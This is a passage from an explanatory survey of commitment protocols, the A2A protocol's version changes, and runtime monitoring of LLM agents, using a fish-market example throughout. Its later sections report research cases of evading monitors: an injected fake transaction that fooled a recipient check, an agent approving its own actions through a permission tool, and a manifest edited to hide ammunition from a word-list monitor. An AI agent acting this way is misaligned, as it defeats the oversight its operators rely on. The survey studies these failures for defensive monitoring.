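The seller cannot make an offer before the request arrives, because it does not yet know the item. The buyer cannot both accept and reject, because each message would create a decision and an order number can have only one. In the flexible version of the purchase, payment and shipment each require only the order number and the item, so they can happen in either order or cross in transit. Each agent can tell from its own record of sent and received messages whether it may send a message.

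This handles harmless shortcuts better than any list of sequences, but it is less natural for orderings that rest on law or custom. A buyer could pay without knowing about the drop-off, but the designer made payment depend on that information to force delivery to come first. A designer could likewise require the message reporting an operation to include a referral number, but the protocol governs only messages, so the surgeon could still operate without a referral. BSPL also does not specify what the messages commit anyone to, so Chopra and colleagues add commitments as a separate layer. For example, an Accept can commit the buyer to pay if the seller delivers.

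### Hard cases

Suppose Bidder 1 receives the fish and finds it rotten. Receiving the fish commits the bidder to pay 40, and on a strict reading that commitment holds until somebody releases the bidder from it. The metacommitment about spoiled fish requires that release. If the release never comes, the market or the auctioneer is at fault, depending on which of them owed the release. A bidder who keeps the money before being released has acted too soon. The rule also assumes that somebody can establish that the fish was spoiled, and the auctioneer and the bidder may well disagree about that.

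Venkatraman and Singh prefer to let agents revoke commitments rather than write every exception into the original promise. They think that listing exceptions would complicate each commitment and still miss cases, such as an auctioneer who withdraws a price because a sudden change in the weather will make fishing harder. Somebody then has to judge each revocation. Singh contrasts a merchant who cancels an order and refunds the customer after a tsunami has destroyed the factory with one who cancels because the price has gone up. Both merchants perform the same operation, so only the rules of the marketplace can make one cancellation legitimate and the other a violation.

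A debtor may also meet the wording of a commitment without serving its purpose. In another of Singh's examples, a merchant commits to supply a particular make of cello string. Sending either the oldest one in stock or a carefully checked one would discharge the commitment. Singh advises against writing such details into the commitment, because no outsider could tell whether the merchant had sent its oldest string. The advice is sound, but it leaves the customer at risk of getting poor goods, and the risk is greater when an agent sells reports or advice. If an agent promises "a market report" and delivers twenty pages of padding, it has complied. A client could ask for a report that covers ten named firms and gives a source for every figure, since a third party can check both, but the commitment usually still won't cover whether the report is any good.

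Two agents can also interpret the same message differently. Singh notes that a stockbroker's price quote to a trader reports the last known trade, while a merchant's quote to a customer is an offer. The offer may last 30 days between businesses and a minute for an airline ticket. If a customer's agent accepts a quote that the seller's agent meant as information, the convention of their setting, if they share one, determines whether it was an offer, regardless of how either agent privately interpreted it. When two agents interact for the first time over A2A with no agreed convention about quotes, there may be no fact about whether the seller has broken a promise.

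Agents that agree on what every message means can still disagree about what they owe, because they have seen different messages. *Tosca* (King, Günay and colleagues, 2017) describes a merchant who must ship soon after a customer pays. The customer pays an escrow service and concludes that the merchant now owes the goods, but nobody tells the merchant about the payment. King and colleagues developed a method that works out from a protocol and its commitments which messages the agents need to forward, in this case a notice of payment from the customer to the merchant. The two sides then agree, but only if the customer sends the notice. If it does not, the merchant will break a commitment it did not know was due. A fairer protocol would start the merchant's time to ship when the notice arrives.

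## When members or rules change during an interaction

Suppose Bidder 1 in the fish market says Yes at 40, takes the bucket and disconnects before paying. Leaving is not one of the six operations on commitments, so disconnecting does not discharge or cancel the debt. The market's records still show that Bidder 1 owes the auctioneer 40, but Bidder 1 is no longer in the market. The debt is now an *orphaned commitment*, one whose debtor or creditor has left.

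### The unpaid fish

A market could deal with the debt in five ways, and each depends on a different record.

| Outcome | Who bears the 40 | What the market needs on record |
|---|---|---|
| Delegation to a successor | Another agent, such as a second one run by the same restaurant | The successor's consent, notice to the auctioneer, and whether Bidder 1 stays liable if the successor defaults |
| Assignment of the claim | Still Bidder 1, who now owes it to a new creditor | The new creditor's name and notice to Bidder 1 |
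| Cancellation with compensation | Bidder 1 pays part and the auctioneer loses the rest | The cancellation, the sum owed instead, and the rule that allowed it |
| Liability of the principal | The restaurant | Who stood behind the name when it said Yes, and proof of the Yes and the delivery |
| Plain loss | The auctioneer | The default, in case the name returns |

Delegation suits the auctioneer best, but Bidder 1 has to arrange it before leaving. If it doesn't, only the market can delegate the commitment, acting as the commitment's context, which Artikis and Pitt describe as the authority that settles disputes between debtor and creditor. The market can hardly impose the commitment on an agent that never agreed to it, so in practice it would have to ask bidders to name a guarantor when they join.

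Assignment is more useful when the creditor leaves than when the debtor does. An auctioneer who is closing down can assign its claim to the market, and Bidder 1 then knows whom to pay. If Bidder 1 has left, assignment only passes the problem of finding it to someone else. A debt collector, for example, might pay the auctioneer 10 for the claim and then have to search for Bidder 1.

The cost of cancellation depends on timing. If Bidder 1 withdraws before delivery, the auctioneer still has the fish and might resell it at 35, so compensation of 5 would cover the loss. After delivery, compensation would have to be the full 40. Researchers differ on whether cancelling is compliant. *Dynamically generated commitment protocols in open systems* (Günay, Winikoff and Yolum, 2014) treats cancelling an active commitment as a violation, while Venkatraman and Singh let the debtor take on a substitute obligation.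 Venkatraman and Singh's approach is better for an open system, because a bidder with a legitimate and affordable way out has a reason to announce that it is leaving.

A claim against the principal is worth pursuing only for larger sums, so small debts often go unpaid, and honest buyers help cover the losses through higher prices. If one buyer in twenty leaves with the fish without paying, the auctioneer has to charge about 42.10 to receive 40 on average.

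An escrow service avoids most of this. In the escrow example of King and colleagues, the customer pays the service first, and the service commits to pass the money to the merchant once the merchant has met its commitment to ship. The customer can then leave without endangering the payment. The service must also be told about the quote and the shipment, or it will not know that it owes the merchant the money.

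### Silence, departure and late arrival

When messages can take any length of time to arrive, an agent waiting for a reply cannot tell whether its partner is slow, has crashed or has left. Deadlines let the system judge compliance without knowing which. King and colleagues give a merchant's commitment two deadlines. The customer must pay within ten time units of the quote, and the goods must ship within five of the payment. If the customer misses the first deadline, the commitment *expires* and nobody is at fault. If the goods don't ship by the second, the merchant has *violated* the commitment, whether it crashed, left or cheated. The fish market has a simpler rule, which treats silence as No.

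When an agent leaves or fails during an interaction, the other members have to decide whether to wait, retry or find a replacement. A system can ask members to announce their departure, report their failures and regularly signal that they are still running. If the signals stop without an announcement, the others know only that they cannot reach the agent. A market might then suspend the agent's role for an hour before treating the agent as gone, which protects an honest agent with a bad connection but delays everyone who is waiting for it.

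A2A has a state for failed tasks but none for an agent that has left. According to Ghumare, a client can ask for a task's state repeatedly, hold a connection open for updates, or register a web address where the agent will send them. If the connection closes before the task reaches a final state, the client should ask for the state again before assuming that the task has failed or the agent has left. The client's own settings can also cause silence. By default, a request returns only when the task has finished or needs input, so a twenty-minute research job may exceed a time limit somewhere on the network while the agent is working normally.

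An agent that joins late may see only new messages and not the ones that created the current obligations. A new bidder in the fish market needs little more than the latest price. A newcomer to the resource-sharing protocol of Artikis also needs to know who holds the resource, how many times in a row that member has received it, and which rules are in force. Artikis used a reasoning program to work out every member's current powers, permissions and obligations from the record of events, and he suggests publishing the results to members. Newcomers then don't have to replay the history, but they have to trust whoever publishes the results. The program also becomes slow when a protocol has many possible states.

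A2A provides something similar for single tasks. According to the release notes in NewReleases' *github a2aproject/a2a-go v1.0.0-alpha.2*, a client reconnecting to a task first receives a snapshot of it. Version 1.0 also lets a client that has lost its task identifiers find its tasks again by listing them. However, *What's New in A2A Protocol v1.0* requires an agent to return only the tasks that the caller is entitled to see. A successor to a departed client therefore needs that client's access rights as well as its obligations.

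### Rules that members can change

Artikis divides a protocol into a fixed core and a few *degrees of freedom*, which members may change while the protocol runs. His resource-sharing protocol has three degrees of freedom.

- The chair can choose the next user in four ways, such as first come, first served or at random.
- One member may receive the resource at most 3, 6 or 9 times in a row.
- The user may perform any type of operation, or only the type it named in its request.

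Three parts of the protocol can change, with 4, 3 and 2 options respectively, so there are 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 possible versions. To switch versions, one member proposes a new version and a second member supports it. If nobody objects, the change takes effect at once. If somebody objects, the two sides argue their case and the members vote at the meta-level. A higher level can change the majority required for that vote, but the rules of the top level are fixed.

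Changing the last degree of freedom can turn a permitted act into a violation. Suppose a member asked for a shared processor to run one type of application. While the rules allow any operation, it may also run a second type. If the others vote for a stricter version that forbids this while the member is still using the processor, its next request to run the second type is a violation. The server can still carry out the request, because the member keeps the power to make it while holding the processor, but the member now risks a sanction.

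If the member sent that request before the vote and it arrived afterwards, the verdict depends on whether the time of sending or the time of arrival counts. The protocol should specify this in advance, and each message should state which version its sender was following. Artikis describes work by Serban and Minsky on a related problem, a "convergence period" during which the components that enforce a law are running different versions of it. Members also need to know whether a repealed rule's past effects still stand. Governatori and colleagues, whose work Artikis also discusses, formalised one kind of repeal that removes a rule along with its past effects, such as an old sanction, and another that leaves those effects in place.

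Artikis restricts rule changes in three ways. First, nobody has the power to propose a version of the rules that the designers consider inconsistent, such as one that gives priority to members who ask for a particular operation and then lets them perform a different one. This rules out 3 of the 24 versions. Second, the new version must be within a maximum distance of the current one, which favours gradual change. The designers define this distance by giving each option a number and treating versions as points in space. Third, the new version must either reach a minimum expected benefit for the system, measured for instance by waiting times, or improve on the current version.

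The distance and benefit limits restrict only what members are permitted to do, so a member can still make a forbidden proposal and risk a sanction. This happens in Artikis's worked example, which has a chair and six other members. Members 3 and 5 want the chair to choose users at random, because they would probably get the resource sooner. They first propose lowering the majority for rule changes from 75% to a simple majority, and five of the six vote in favour. Member 5 then proposes random choice, which is forbidden because it would make the system work less well. Member 5 loses its vote as a sanction, but the motion passes by three to two. Under the old 75% rule it would have failed, even with member 5's support. The chair then gives the resource to member 3, although member 1 had asked first.

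Such limits therefore deter a proposal only if the sanction would harm the proposer more than the change would benefit it. Designers could remove the power to make such proposals, but members might then be unable to make a large change in an emergency. Artikis's design allows for raising the maximum distance when conditions change. He also mentions that a system could bar recent arrivals from voting on the rules. This would make it harder to pack a vote with new agents, but honest newcomers would be bound by rules they had no say in.

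### Protocols made for the agents present

Sometimes no existing protocol suits the agents that want to interact. Günay and colleagues give the example of a barter agent that joins a market where everyone else pays in money. A delivery service may also be unavailable, or a customer may run out of cash. In their design, one agent generates possible protocols from its own abilities and its beliefs about what the others offer and want in return. It then ranks the protocols and proposes them to the agents involved.

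In their example, a customer wants furniture. A merchant sells it ready-made, two builders can make it from materials the customer supplies, and a shop sells materials and tools. The algorithm works backwards from the goal. If a builder could make the furniture but needs tools, obtaining tools becomes a new goal, and the algorithm adds a commitment from the shop to supply them once the customer has paid. It finds seven protocols in all.

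The customer ranks the seven protocols by expected value, which is each benefit multiplied by the customer's trust in the agents who must deliver it, minus the cost. The customer values furniture at 15 and trusts the merchant at 0.9. Buying ready-made costs 12, so its expected value is 15 × 0.9 − 12 = 1.5. The customer trusts the second builder at only 0.2, and trusts the shop at 0.7 for materials and 0.6 for tools, so its trust in getting furniture this way is 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.084. The tools are worth 8, which brings the expected benefit to 15 × 0.084 + 8 × 0.6 = 6.06. One protocol using this builder costs 16, so its expected value is −9.94. Without the trust figures, buying ready-made would have ranked last of the seven instead of first.

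The customer proposes each commitment in its preferred protocol to the agent that would owe it. If an agent refuses, the customer tells those that had already accepted that the protocol is cancelled, then tries the next one. Unlike a vote, this procedure cannot bind an agent that has not agreed. If an agent leaves, the customer can also recover by looking for another protocol with the remaining agents.

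Günay and colleagues prove that every protocol their algorithm generates gives the customer a way to reach its goal, but the proof assumes that the other agents meet their active commitments whenever they can. The ranking allows for the risk of default, but a customer dealing with strangers may have little basis for its trust figures and may be wrong about what those strangers want. An outside monitor also needs a copy of the agreed protocol, because it cannot look up rules that two agents have just created.

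### A2A's move from 0.3 to 1.0

In practice, most rule changes come from a standards project rather than a vote. The change from A2A 0.3 to 1.0 altered the form of even simple messages. An agent reporting a finished task used to send "completed" and now sends "TASK_STATE_COMPLETED". Text used to carry a label giving its type, but now the field name indicates the type. The agent's address moved from a separate field on the agent card into a list of interfaces, each with its own protocol version.

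*The A2A 1.0 Milestone* reports a test of two clients, one for each protocol version, against an old server, a new server, and a new server with compatibility mode on. Five of the six pairings worked. The old client failed with the plain new server because it looked for the address in the old place on the agent's card and stopped before sending any message. Compatibility mode fixes this, but it is off by default, and the operator also has to list both versions on the card. Platforms that keep their own copy of the card need to update that too.

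Operators willing to upgrade could face a further delay while they waited for their software kits, in Python and Java as well as JavaScript. NewReleases' *github a2aproject/a2a-python v1.0.0-alpha.1* (2026) dates a 1.0 test release for Python to 10 April, about a month after the specification froze. Quarkus' *A2A Java SDK 1.0.0.Beta1 Released* lists support for both versions at once as future work for the Java kit, and its *A2A Java SDK 1.0.0.CR1 Released* reports that the next stage added it.

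Some of the changes affected behaviour as well as format. According to Ghumare, servers running 0.3 accepted an agent that mixed a quick reply with updates on a task. Under 1.0 the same agent gets an error, which developers may discover only when the program runs. A network's rules can also conflict with the current standard, 1.0. MuleSoft's *Agent Network Best Practices* requires agent cards on its networks to declare version 0.3 and warns against anything newer, so an agent that moved entirely to 1.0 would break the network's rule.

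Any of these failures can happen without misconduct. A client must state its protocol version with every 1.0 request, and a server treats a request without one as 0.3, so a forgotten line of code can make a new client look like an old one. Before any sanction, a monitor should compare the version declared in the request with those listed on the agent card at the time. If they don't match, it should tell both operators. An agent should be treated less leniently if it keeps claiming incompatibility after its operator has fixed the problem, and does so only when a payment is due.

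## Detecting violations from observed behaviour

Once a monitor has ruled out a version mismatch, it has to judge an agent by its messages. Venkatraman and Singh developed a four-step method that any member of an open system could use to do this.

1. Each message carries a timestamp that shows which earlier messages its sender could have known about.
2. Each observer uses the timestamps to order the messages it has sent and received.
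3. The observer translates the messages into operations on commitments, such as creating or discharging one.
4. A model-checking algorithm determines whether the protocol's rules hold in the resulting record.

Unlike verification in advance, this check does not require anybody's code, because the algorithm's model contains only what the agents actually did.

### Putting messages in order

Agents on different machines share no clock, and messages can take any length of time to arrive, so the order of arrival doesn't reliably show what happened first. *Vector clocks* solve part of this problem. Each agent counts the messages it has sent and received, and keeps the highest count it has heard of for every other agent. It attaches all these counts to each message it sends. The receiver keeps the larger of the two counts for each agent, then adds one to its own.

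A fish market with two bidders needs lists of three numbers: the auctioneer's count, Bidder 1's and Bidder 2's. Everyone starts at [0,0,0].

| Message | Timestamp | Receiver's clock afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The auctioneer offers Bidder 1 the fish at 50 | [1,0,0] | [1,1,0] |
| The auctioneer offers Bidder 2 the fish at 50 | [2,0,0] | [2,0,1] |
| Bidder 1 says No | [1,2,0] | [3,2,0] |
| Bidder 2 says No | [2,0,2] | [4,2,2] |
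| The auctioneer offers Bidder 1 the fish at 40 | [5,2,2] | [5,3,2] |
| The auctioneer offers Bidder 2 the fish at 40 | [6,2,2] | [6,2,3] |
| Bidder 1 says Yes | [5,4,2] | [7,4,2] |

The auctioneer then hands over the fish and Bidder 1 pays, and the method treats both events as messages too.

One timestamp is later than another if it is higher in at least one entry and lower in none. The Yes at [5,4,2] is later than the offer at [5,2,2], so Bidder 1 had seen the price of 40 when it answered. The two refusals, [1,2,0] and [2,0,2], are each higher than the other in at least one entry, so neither is later, and neither bidder could have been reacting to the other. The record is therefore only partially ordered. It also differs between observers. The auctioneer has all seven messages, while Bidder 1 has only the two offers it received and its own two answers.

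Lists with fixed positions require a fixed membership. Venkatraman and Singh point out that pairing each count with an agent's name would suit a changing membership. The Yes message would then carry A:5, B1:4, B2:2. A third bidder could join by adding its own name to its first message, and if Bidder 2 left, its count would stop rising. The lists would accumulate the names of departed members, so a busy market would need a rule for dropping them.

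### From the record to a verdict

Bidder 1's Yes creates a commitment to pay 40 if it gets the fish, and the condition of this commitment is a formula in temporal logic:

AG(fish → AF paid40)

AG means "at every point on every path" and AF means "on every path, sooner or later". The formula is true if payment eventually follows whenever the auctioneer has delivered the fish.

Unordered messages complicate the check. An observer's record branches where messages have no order between them, and all of those messages happened, whereas the branches in ordinary model checking are alternative futures, of which only one will happen. A strict check would list every order in which the recorded messages could have occurred. If ten bidders answered at once, their answers alone could have come in 10! = 3,628,800 orders.

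Venkatraman and Singh prove that the message that creates a commitment always comes before the one that finally resolves it, even if agents delegated or assigned the commitment in between. They then use this result to prove that the algorithm can check the partially ordered record directly, as long as it looks for the payment on some branch instead of on every branch. This requires a few extra messages whenever agents delegate or assign a commitment. Observers can keep their records small by deleting messages about resolved commitments.

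### Who can prove what

Checking a rule against a member's own record gives the same result as checking it against a record of the whole system, provided the member sees every commitment the rule mentions. The same holds for a group of members who pool their records, provided they see all of those commitments between them. These results are the last two theorems in the paper, and their consequences are very different for the auctioneer and the bidders.

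The auctioneer is the creditor for Bidder 1's payment, so its record contains the Yes, the delivery and any payment. Venkatraman and Singh conclude that the auctioneer can immediately establish that a bidder who backs down is cheating. This is right if the bidder sends a cancellation, but if the bidder goes silent, the auctioneer can tell only that the money has not arrived yet.

Bidder 1 is less able to detect a violation. If it says Yes and receives no fish, the auctioneer may have cheated, or Bidder 2 may also have said Yes, which would have released the auctioneer from its obligation to deliver. Bidder 1 observes the same four messages in either case. The timestamps hardly help. When the offer of 40 arrived with a 2 in the last place of its timestamp, Bidder 1 could infer that Bidder 2 had taken two steps, but not that the second was a refusal.

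If Bidder 2 shares its record and it contains no Yes, the two bidders together can prove that the auctioneer violated the protocol. With ten bidders, all ten would have to share their records, because any bidder who held back might have said Yes. If every message is broadcast, any agent that receives them all can collect the full record alone. Agents that exchange private messages have to pool their evidence, and rival bidders may be reluctant to show one another their answers.

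The theorems also assume that every message arrives, no agent is malicious, and nobody forges a timestamp. These assumptions are hard to accept in an open system, since a bidder who would keep the fish without paying might also deny having received it. Bidder 2 could likewise protect a dishonest auctioneer by claiming to have said Yes. The method catches agents who break their promises but tell the truth about their messages. Venkatraman and Singh leave faked messages and false denials to future research. Digital signatures would deal with many of the fakes, but an agent could still deny that a message had arrived.

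*Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (2026) applies vector clocks to language-model agents. The agents' messages also carry the latest known values of certain variables, and each agent evaluates its own rules as messages arrive. In the fish market, the auctioneer's next message to Bidder 1 could then include Bidder 2's answer. Bidder 1 would no longer need Bidder 2's record, but it would have to trust the auctioneer, which it suspects.

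### Events that one party cannot see

Compliance sometimes depends on an event other than a message between the parties, and one of them may not observe it. Baldoni, Baroglio and colleagues, in *Composing and Verifying Commitment-Based Multiagent Protocols*, give the example of a shopkeeper who sends goods by courier. The client sees the delivery and knows that the shopkeeper has complied, but the shopkeeper does not see it and so cannot tell whether its own commitment is still open. They prove that this problem can arise when two protocols are combined, even if the parties can verify each one separately.

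Their solution is to make the courier answerable for what it reports. When the courier marks the parcel as delivered, it takes on a *dialectical commitment*, which is a commitment that a statement is true rather than a commitment to bring something about. The shopkeeper and the courier agree in advance to treat such a report as if it were the delivery. If the report is false, the courier has violated its dialectical commitment. This makes lying riskier, but somebody still has to discover the lie. Here the client would, because it is waiting for the parcel.

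### Duties without deadlines

A finite record can show that a bidder fulfilled a duty to pay, but if the duty has no deadline, the record can never show a violation, because the money could still arrive later. A single event can show that a prohibition such as "never sell the fish twice" has been broken. Some rules are not *monitorable*, meaning that no finite record can confirm or refute them. One example is "every buyer eventually pays" in a market that never closes, where the next sale may create a new debt and the next payment may clear it.

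*AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) checks rules for agents that use tools. One example, G(search → F cite), requires every search to be followed eventually by a citation. Before each tool call, the program checks only the rules that the call could definitely break. It checks the "eventually" rules when the run ends, because a citation could still come before then. This works because an agent's task has a clear end. The designer of a market with no clear end has to set deadlines.

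Checking deadlines requires clocks that measure elapsed time, which vector clocks do not, and the agents must agree on whose clock counts. Metric temporal logic can express time limits. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues tested a rule that an agent may export data only if somebody has consented in the last 24 hours. The monitor passed an export 12 hours after consent and flagged the same action at 48 hours.

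Some monitors measure how recent an event is by counting events instead of hours, so filtering out events can change their verdicts. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) describes a rule that an approval must fall within the last six events that the monitor observes. Filtering out routine diagnostic messages to save effort leaves fewer events between the approval and the action, so a stale approval can pass as a recent one.

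### Imperfect monitors

Ferrando proves that a monitor can judge compliance with a rule exactly if and only if the correct verdict is the same for any two runs that look the same to the monitor. Bidder 1's case fails this test because Bidder 1 cannot distinguish an honest auctioneer with two Yes answers from a cheating auctioneer with one. A better algorithm would not help, because the record lacks the information needed to tell them apart.

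Imperfect monitoring therefore involves a trade-off between two errors. Bidder 1 will accuse honest auctioneers if it treats missing fish as proof of cheating, but it will let dishonest ones escape if it always gives the auctioneer the benefit of the doubt. Ferrando produced both errors in a small experiment with six forbidden requests and two legitimate ones. Agents could send a report about an incident only if somebody had approved a report on that incident.

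| What the monitor for approvals received | Forbidden reports sent | Legitimate reports blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals and requests, labelled by incident | 0 of 6 | 0 of 2 |
| The same events without the labels | 1 of 6 | 0 of 2 |
| Requests only | 0 of 6 | 2 of 2 |

Without labels, an approval for one incident covered a report on another. Without any approvals in view, every report looked unauthorised.

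A designer can sometimes replace a rule that the monitor cannot check with one that it can. Suppose a market forbids the sale of spoiled fish, but its monitor can only see when the boat landed. A ban on selling fish more than a day after landing would be easy to monitor, but it would penalise an auctioneer who had kept older fish on ice and miss one who had let fresh fish spoil in the sun. Shortening the limit would catch more spoiled fish but penalise more sales of good fish, and lengthening it would do the reverse. The right limit depends partly on the penalty, because a mistaken warning does much less harm than a mistaken expulsion.

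### Turning a written policy into formulas

Most organisations write their rules in ordinary language. To monitor a language-model agent, somebody has to translate these rules into formulas about events that appear in the agent's record. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues began with the idea that risky actions need prior approval and wrote five general rules, for destructive actions, disabling protections, payments, sending data out, and changing devices or settings. The first is

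□∀a (destructive(a) → ◆approved(a))

Here □ means "always" and ◆ means "at some earlier time", so the formula requires an approval before every destructive action. A program then has to decide which events count as destructive actions or approvals. The paper's program looked for words such as "delete" and "confirm" in the names of the tools that the agent used. At first it also looked for "ack", short for "acknowledge", and so counted some unrelated Slack tools as approvals because "Slack" contains "ack". Correcting this and a similar labelling error raised the measured detection rate from 61.6% to 70.1% without any change to the formula.

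Checking compliance with one clause may require several kinds of evidence. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) considers a rule that aircraft under a protective medical marking may carry only medical cargo. In the paper's example, an agent obtains the marking, plans a flight across the front line, and edits the manifest so that the free text mentions ammunition but the cargo field looks normal. The aircraft then crosses the line. Each step would be acceptable by itself. The paper splits the rule into parts about place, the order and timing of events, and the meaning of the text. A separate monitor checks each part, and the system combines their verdicts.

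Language models can do some of the translation. In *interwhen* (2026), a model reads a policy, writes a small checking program for each rule, and lists the situations in which to run it. For a rule about refunds, the program compares the account receiving the refund with the account that paid. For some rules, the model also writes a formal specification and a proof, in the proof language Lean, that the program matches it. The specification may still misstate the policy. This is a serious gap because models often changed the meaning of the rules in the translation tests that Dantas and colleagues reviewed.

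*Tether* (2026) addresses a different source of error, the gaps that can remain in a policy even when each rule is sensible. Its test policy contains 24 rules, plus lists of permitted items and exceptions. The user states a property that the whole policy should guarantee, for example that secret data never reaches the agent. A language model then looks for a proof that the property holds in runs of any length, and Lean checks the proof. If the policy has a gap, the search may instead produce a run that violates the property. This checks the translation better than rereading 24 rules does, but only for properties the user thought to state.

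### Verdicts other than yes or no

A monitor may return "undecided" for different reasons, and the right response depends on the reason. If the run is not over, the monitor should wait. If the monitor has crashed or missed its time limit, Ferrando's system follows a preset policy that either allows the action or blocks it. Allowing the action keeps the system working but gives a dishonest agent a reason to overload the monitor.

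The evidence may also be weak. The medical-flight system has four verdicts: satisfied, presumably satisfied, presumably violated and violated. All its rules concern the past or the present, so later events never change a verdict. "Presumably" means that the verdict rests on a rough method, in this case a search of free text for a fixed list of suspicious words. A definite violation leads to a refusal, while a presumed one goes to a human operator unless the user has chosen a stricter setting. This is a sensible way to handle both false alarms and missed violations, but nobody has measured how often the word list is right, so the probability that a "presumably violated" verdict is correct is unknown.

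A monitor can also apply a violation verdict for too long. Under the rule "the agent never makes an unapproved request", one blocked attempt breaks the rule permanently. A monitor that refused everything after a violation would then refuse approved requests too. Ferrando recommends keeping the failed attempt on record and judging each new request on whether it is permitted now. Other members may want to know that the agent tried.

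### Detection rates and false alarms

Kekatos and colleagues ran the largest of these tests, replaying only runs that other researchers had recorded and published. The runs came from AgentDojo, STAC and R-Judge. In AgentDojo, attackers plant instructions in emails and other material that an agent reads. STAC consists of chains of innocent-looking steps that end in a harmful one. R-Judge contains agent records labelled safe or unsafe. The AgentDojo figures below are for GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model.

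| Rules and data | Violations detected | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Five general rules, AgentDojo | 1,354 of 1,931 (70.1%) | 36 of 123 (29.3%) |
| Five general rules, STAC | 347 of 483 (71.8%) | No harmless runs in the data |
| Five general rules, R-Judge | 71 of 301 (23.6%) | 44 of 270 (16.3%) |
| Payment rule alone, AgentDojo banking | 79.2% | 11 of 25 (44.0%) |
| Payments to unknown recipients only, AgentDojo banking | 403 of 576 (70.0%) | 6 of 25 (24.0%) |

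With a false-alarm rate of 29.3%, most of the monitor's accusations would be false when attacks are rare. Suppose that 20 runs in every 1,000 contain a successful attack. At these rates, the monitor would catch 14 of them but also flag about 287 harmless runs, so roughly 19 in 20 accusations would be false. The researchers recommend the general rules only for choosing which runs a person should review.

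The rule "no payment without approval" flagged every payment in the AgentDojo records because those records contain no approvals. Each run has a single user message, at the start, so nobody had a chance to approve anything later. The checking software did not cause this, since four monitoring programs, one with a machine-checked proof of correctness, flagged exactly the same 347 STAC chains. In R-Judge, many of the unsafe records involve bad advice or leaked private information, which a rule about the order of actions will not catch.

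Better records would help considerably. In τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations, 52.5% of 1,980 runs contain a user's explicit permission before the agent changes anything. As the last row of the table shows, letting the monitor check whether a recipient had appeared in the account's earlier transactions reduced false alarms from 11 to 6 of the 25 harmless banking runs, although the monitor also missed some more attacks. With only 25 runs, the exact rates are very uncertain, but false alarms also fell across 700 harmless banking runs pooled from many models.

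Kekatos and colleagues report far better figures for the medical-flight system, which they tested on simulated missions. Each of its three monitors alone missed seven of nine attacks, and the best pair missed three. On the strict setting, all three together caught every attack and flagged none of nine harmless runs. The system also made no errors in 400 generated runs for each of two kinds of mission. But the researchers designed the attacks around their own rules, and the monitors had all the records they needed. An attacker who paraphrased the manifest could get past the word list. The replayed runs are probably a better guide than these results to how well monitoring works with the records developers keep today.

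Elkoussy and Perez studied ordinary mistakes rather than attacks. They gave seven language models tasks with a prescribed procedure of 2 to 50 tool calls, and ran each model 360 times in each setting. Calling tools in the wrong order was the most common weakness for every model. In one setting, the monitor stopped a call that broke a rule and warned the agent, but let the call through if the agent repeated it. Five of the seven models complied better in this setting, and the weakest models gained the most, but two strong models did slightly worse. The agents rarely repeated a call after a warning, which suggests most of their violations were errors. A harsher setting ended the run after three violations of the same rule, and four of the models had their worst results in it.

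One measure of compliance is the weighted share of the rules that an agent followed, between 0 and 1. This is useful for comparing or training models, but an agent that scores 0.95 has still broken a rule. If that rule required it to pay a seller, following the others does not make up for the missing payment.

### Evidence that the accused can write

The 1999 method assumed that nobody would tamper with the evidence, and the recent experiments show that a monitor can fail when someone does. In the banking test, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues added one line to the material that the agent read, formatted to look like an earlier transaction with the attacker. The monitor then accepted the attacker as a known recipient in 94% of the 403 runs that it had previously flagged. The researchers changed the monitor to trust a name only if it came back in answer to a lookup that the agent had actually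 made. This stopped the attack in every run without changing the detection or false-alarm rates. An attacker who controlled the bank's lookup service could still defeat the monitor.

An agent may also approve its own actions. In the medical-flight simulation, the agent had access to the tool that grants permission to release a patient's record and used it to grant itself permission. The monitor for order and timing therefore found the required approval. The corrected version accepts an approval only from somebody other than the agent it authorises. In open systems, one principal may run several agents, so the monitor should also reject approvals from other agents run by the same principal.

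### Monitoring a negotiation over A2A

Ferrando's software can observe A2A traffic, including messages, task requests and status updates, but not what happens inside the remote agent. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) presents a monitor designed specifically for negotiations between agents that use A2A and MCP. It sits between the two agents and checks each message before delivery. For each protocol, a designer supplies a file that lists the message types, the fields each must contain and the rules that connect them. In bargaining, for instance, each offer must carry the next turn number, and nobody may change the deadline.

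In one sealed-bid auction protocol, each bidder first sends a code computed from its bid and a random number, then reveals both after bidding closes. Anyone can recompute the code to check whether the bidder changed its bid, so the protocol itself makes bidders produce the evidence a monitor needs.

If a message breaks a firm rule, the monitor returns it to the sender using A2A's "input required" state. If a message is valid but looks like a mistake, such as an offer that leaves the sender worse off than its last one, the monitor attaches a note and delivers it. The bargaining tests used two Llama models from Meta, with 30 trials per condition. Efficiency is the two agents' combined gain as a share of the maximum possible.

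| Model and condition | Reached agreement | Mean efficiency when they agreed | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, free conversation | 90% | 0.753 | 0.102 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, protocol only | 100% | 0.758 | 0.152 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, protocol and monitor | 100% | 0.782 | 0.083 |
| Llama 4 Scout, free conversation | 93.3% | 0.761 | 0.093 |
| Llama 4 Scout, protocol only | 100% | 0.835 | 0.066 |
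| Llama 4 Scout, protocol and monitor | 100% | 0.828 | 0.058 |

When Albayaydh and Zhao read the three failed conversations in the first row, they found that two had ended in agreements their software had missed, so the true agreement rate was about 97%. They regard more predictable outcomes as the monitor's clearest benefit. The evidence is reasonable for the smaller model, but with 30 trials the larger model's change from 0.066 to 0.058 could easily be chance. These figures also measure how good the bargains were, not how many violations the monitor caught or how often it was wrong.

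The auction results show the same distinction. Under the auction's rules, each bidder does best by bidding exactly what the item is worth to it. Llama 4 Scout did so in all 30 trials and Llama 3.1 8B in only one. Bidding less than the item's value breaks no rule of the auction, so a monitor that penalised it would be enforcing rational behaviour, which Venkatraman and Singh deliberately kept out of protocols. Albayaydh and Zhao, however, treat not bidding the true value as a failure that a monitor should help to expose.

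The monitor also cannot detect manipulation within the permitted format. A seller's agent could fill in every field correctly but falsely claim in the accompanying text that another buyer has just offered more. The message would still pass every check.

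## Making violations impossible: mediated interaction and guards

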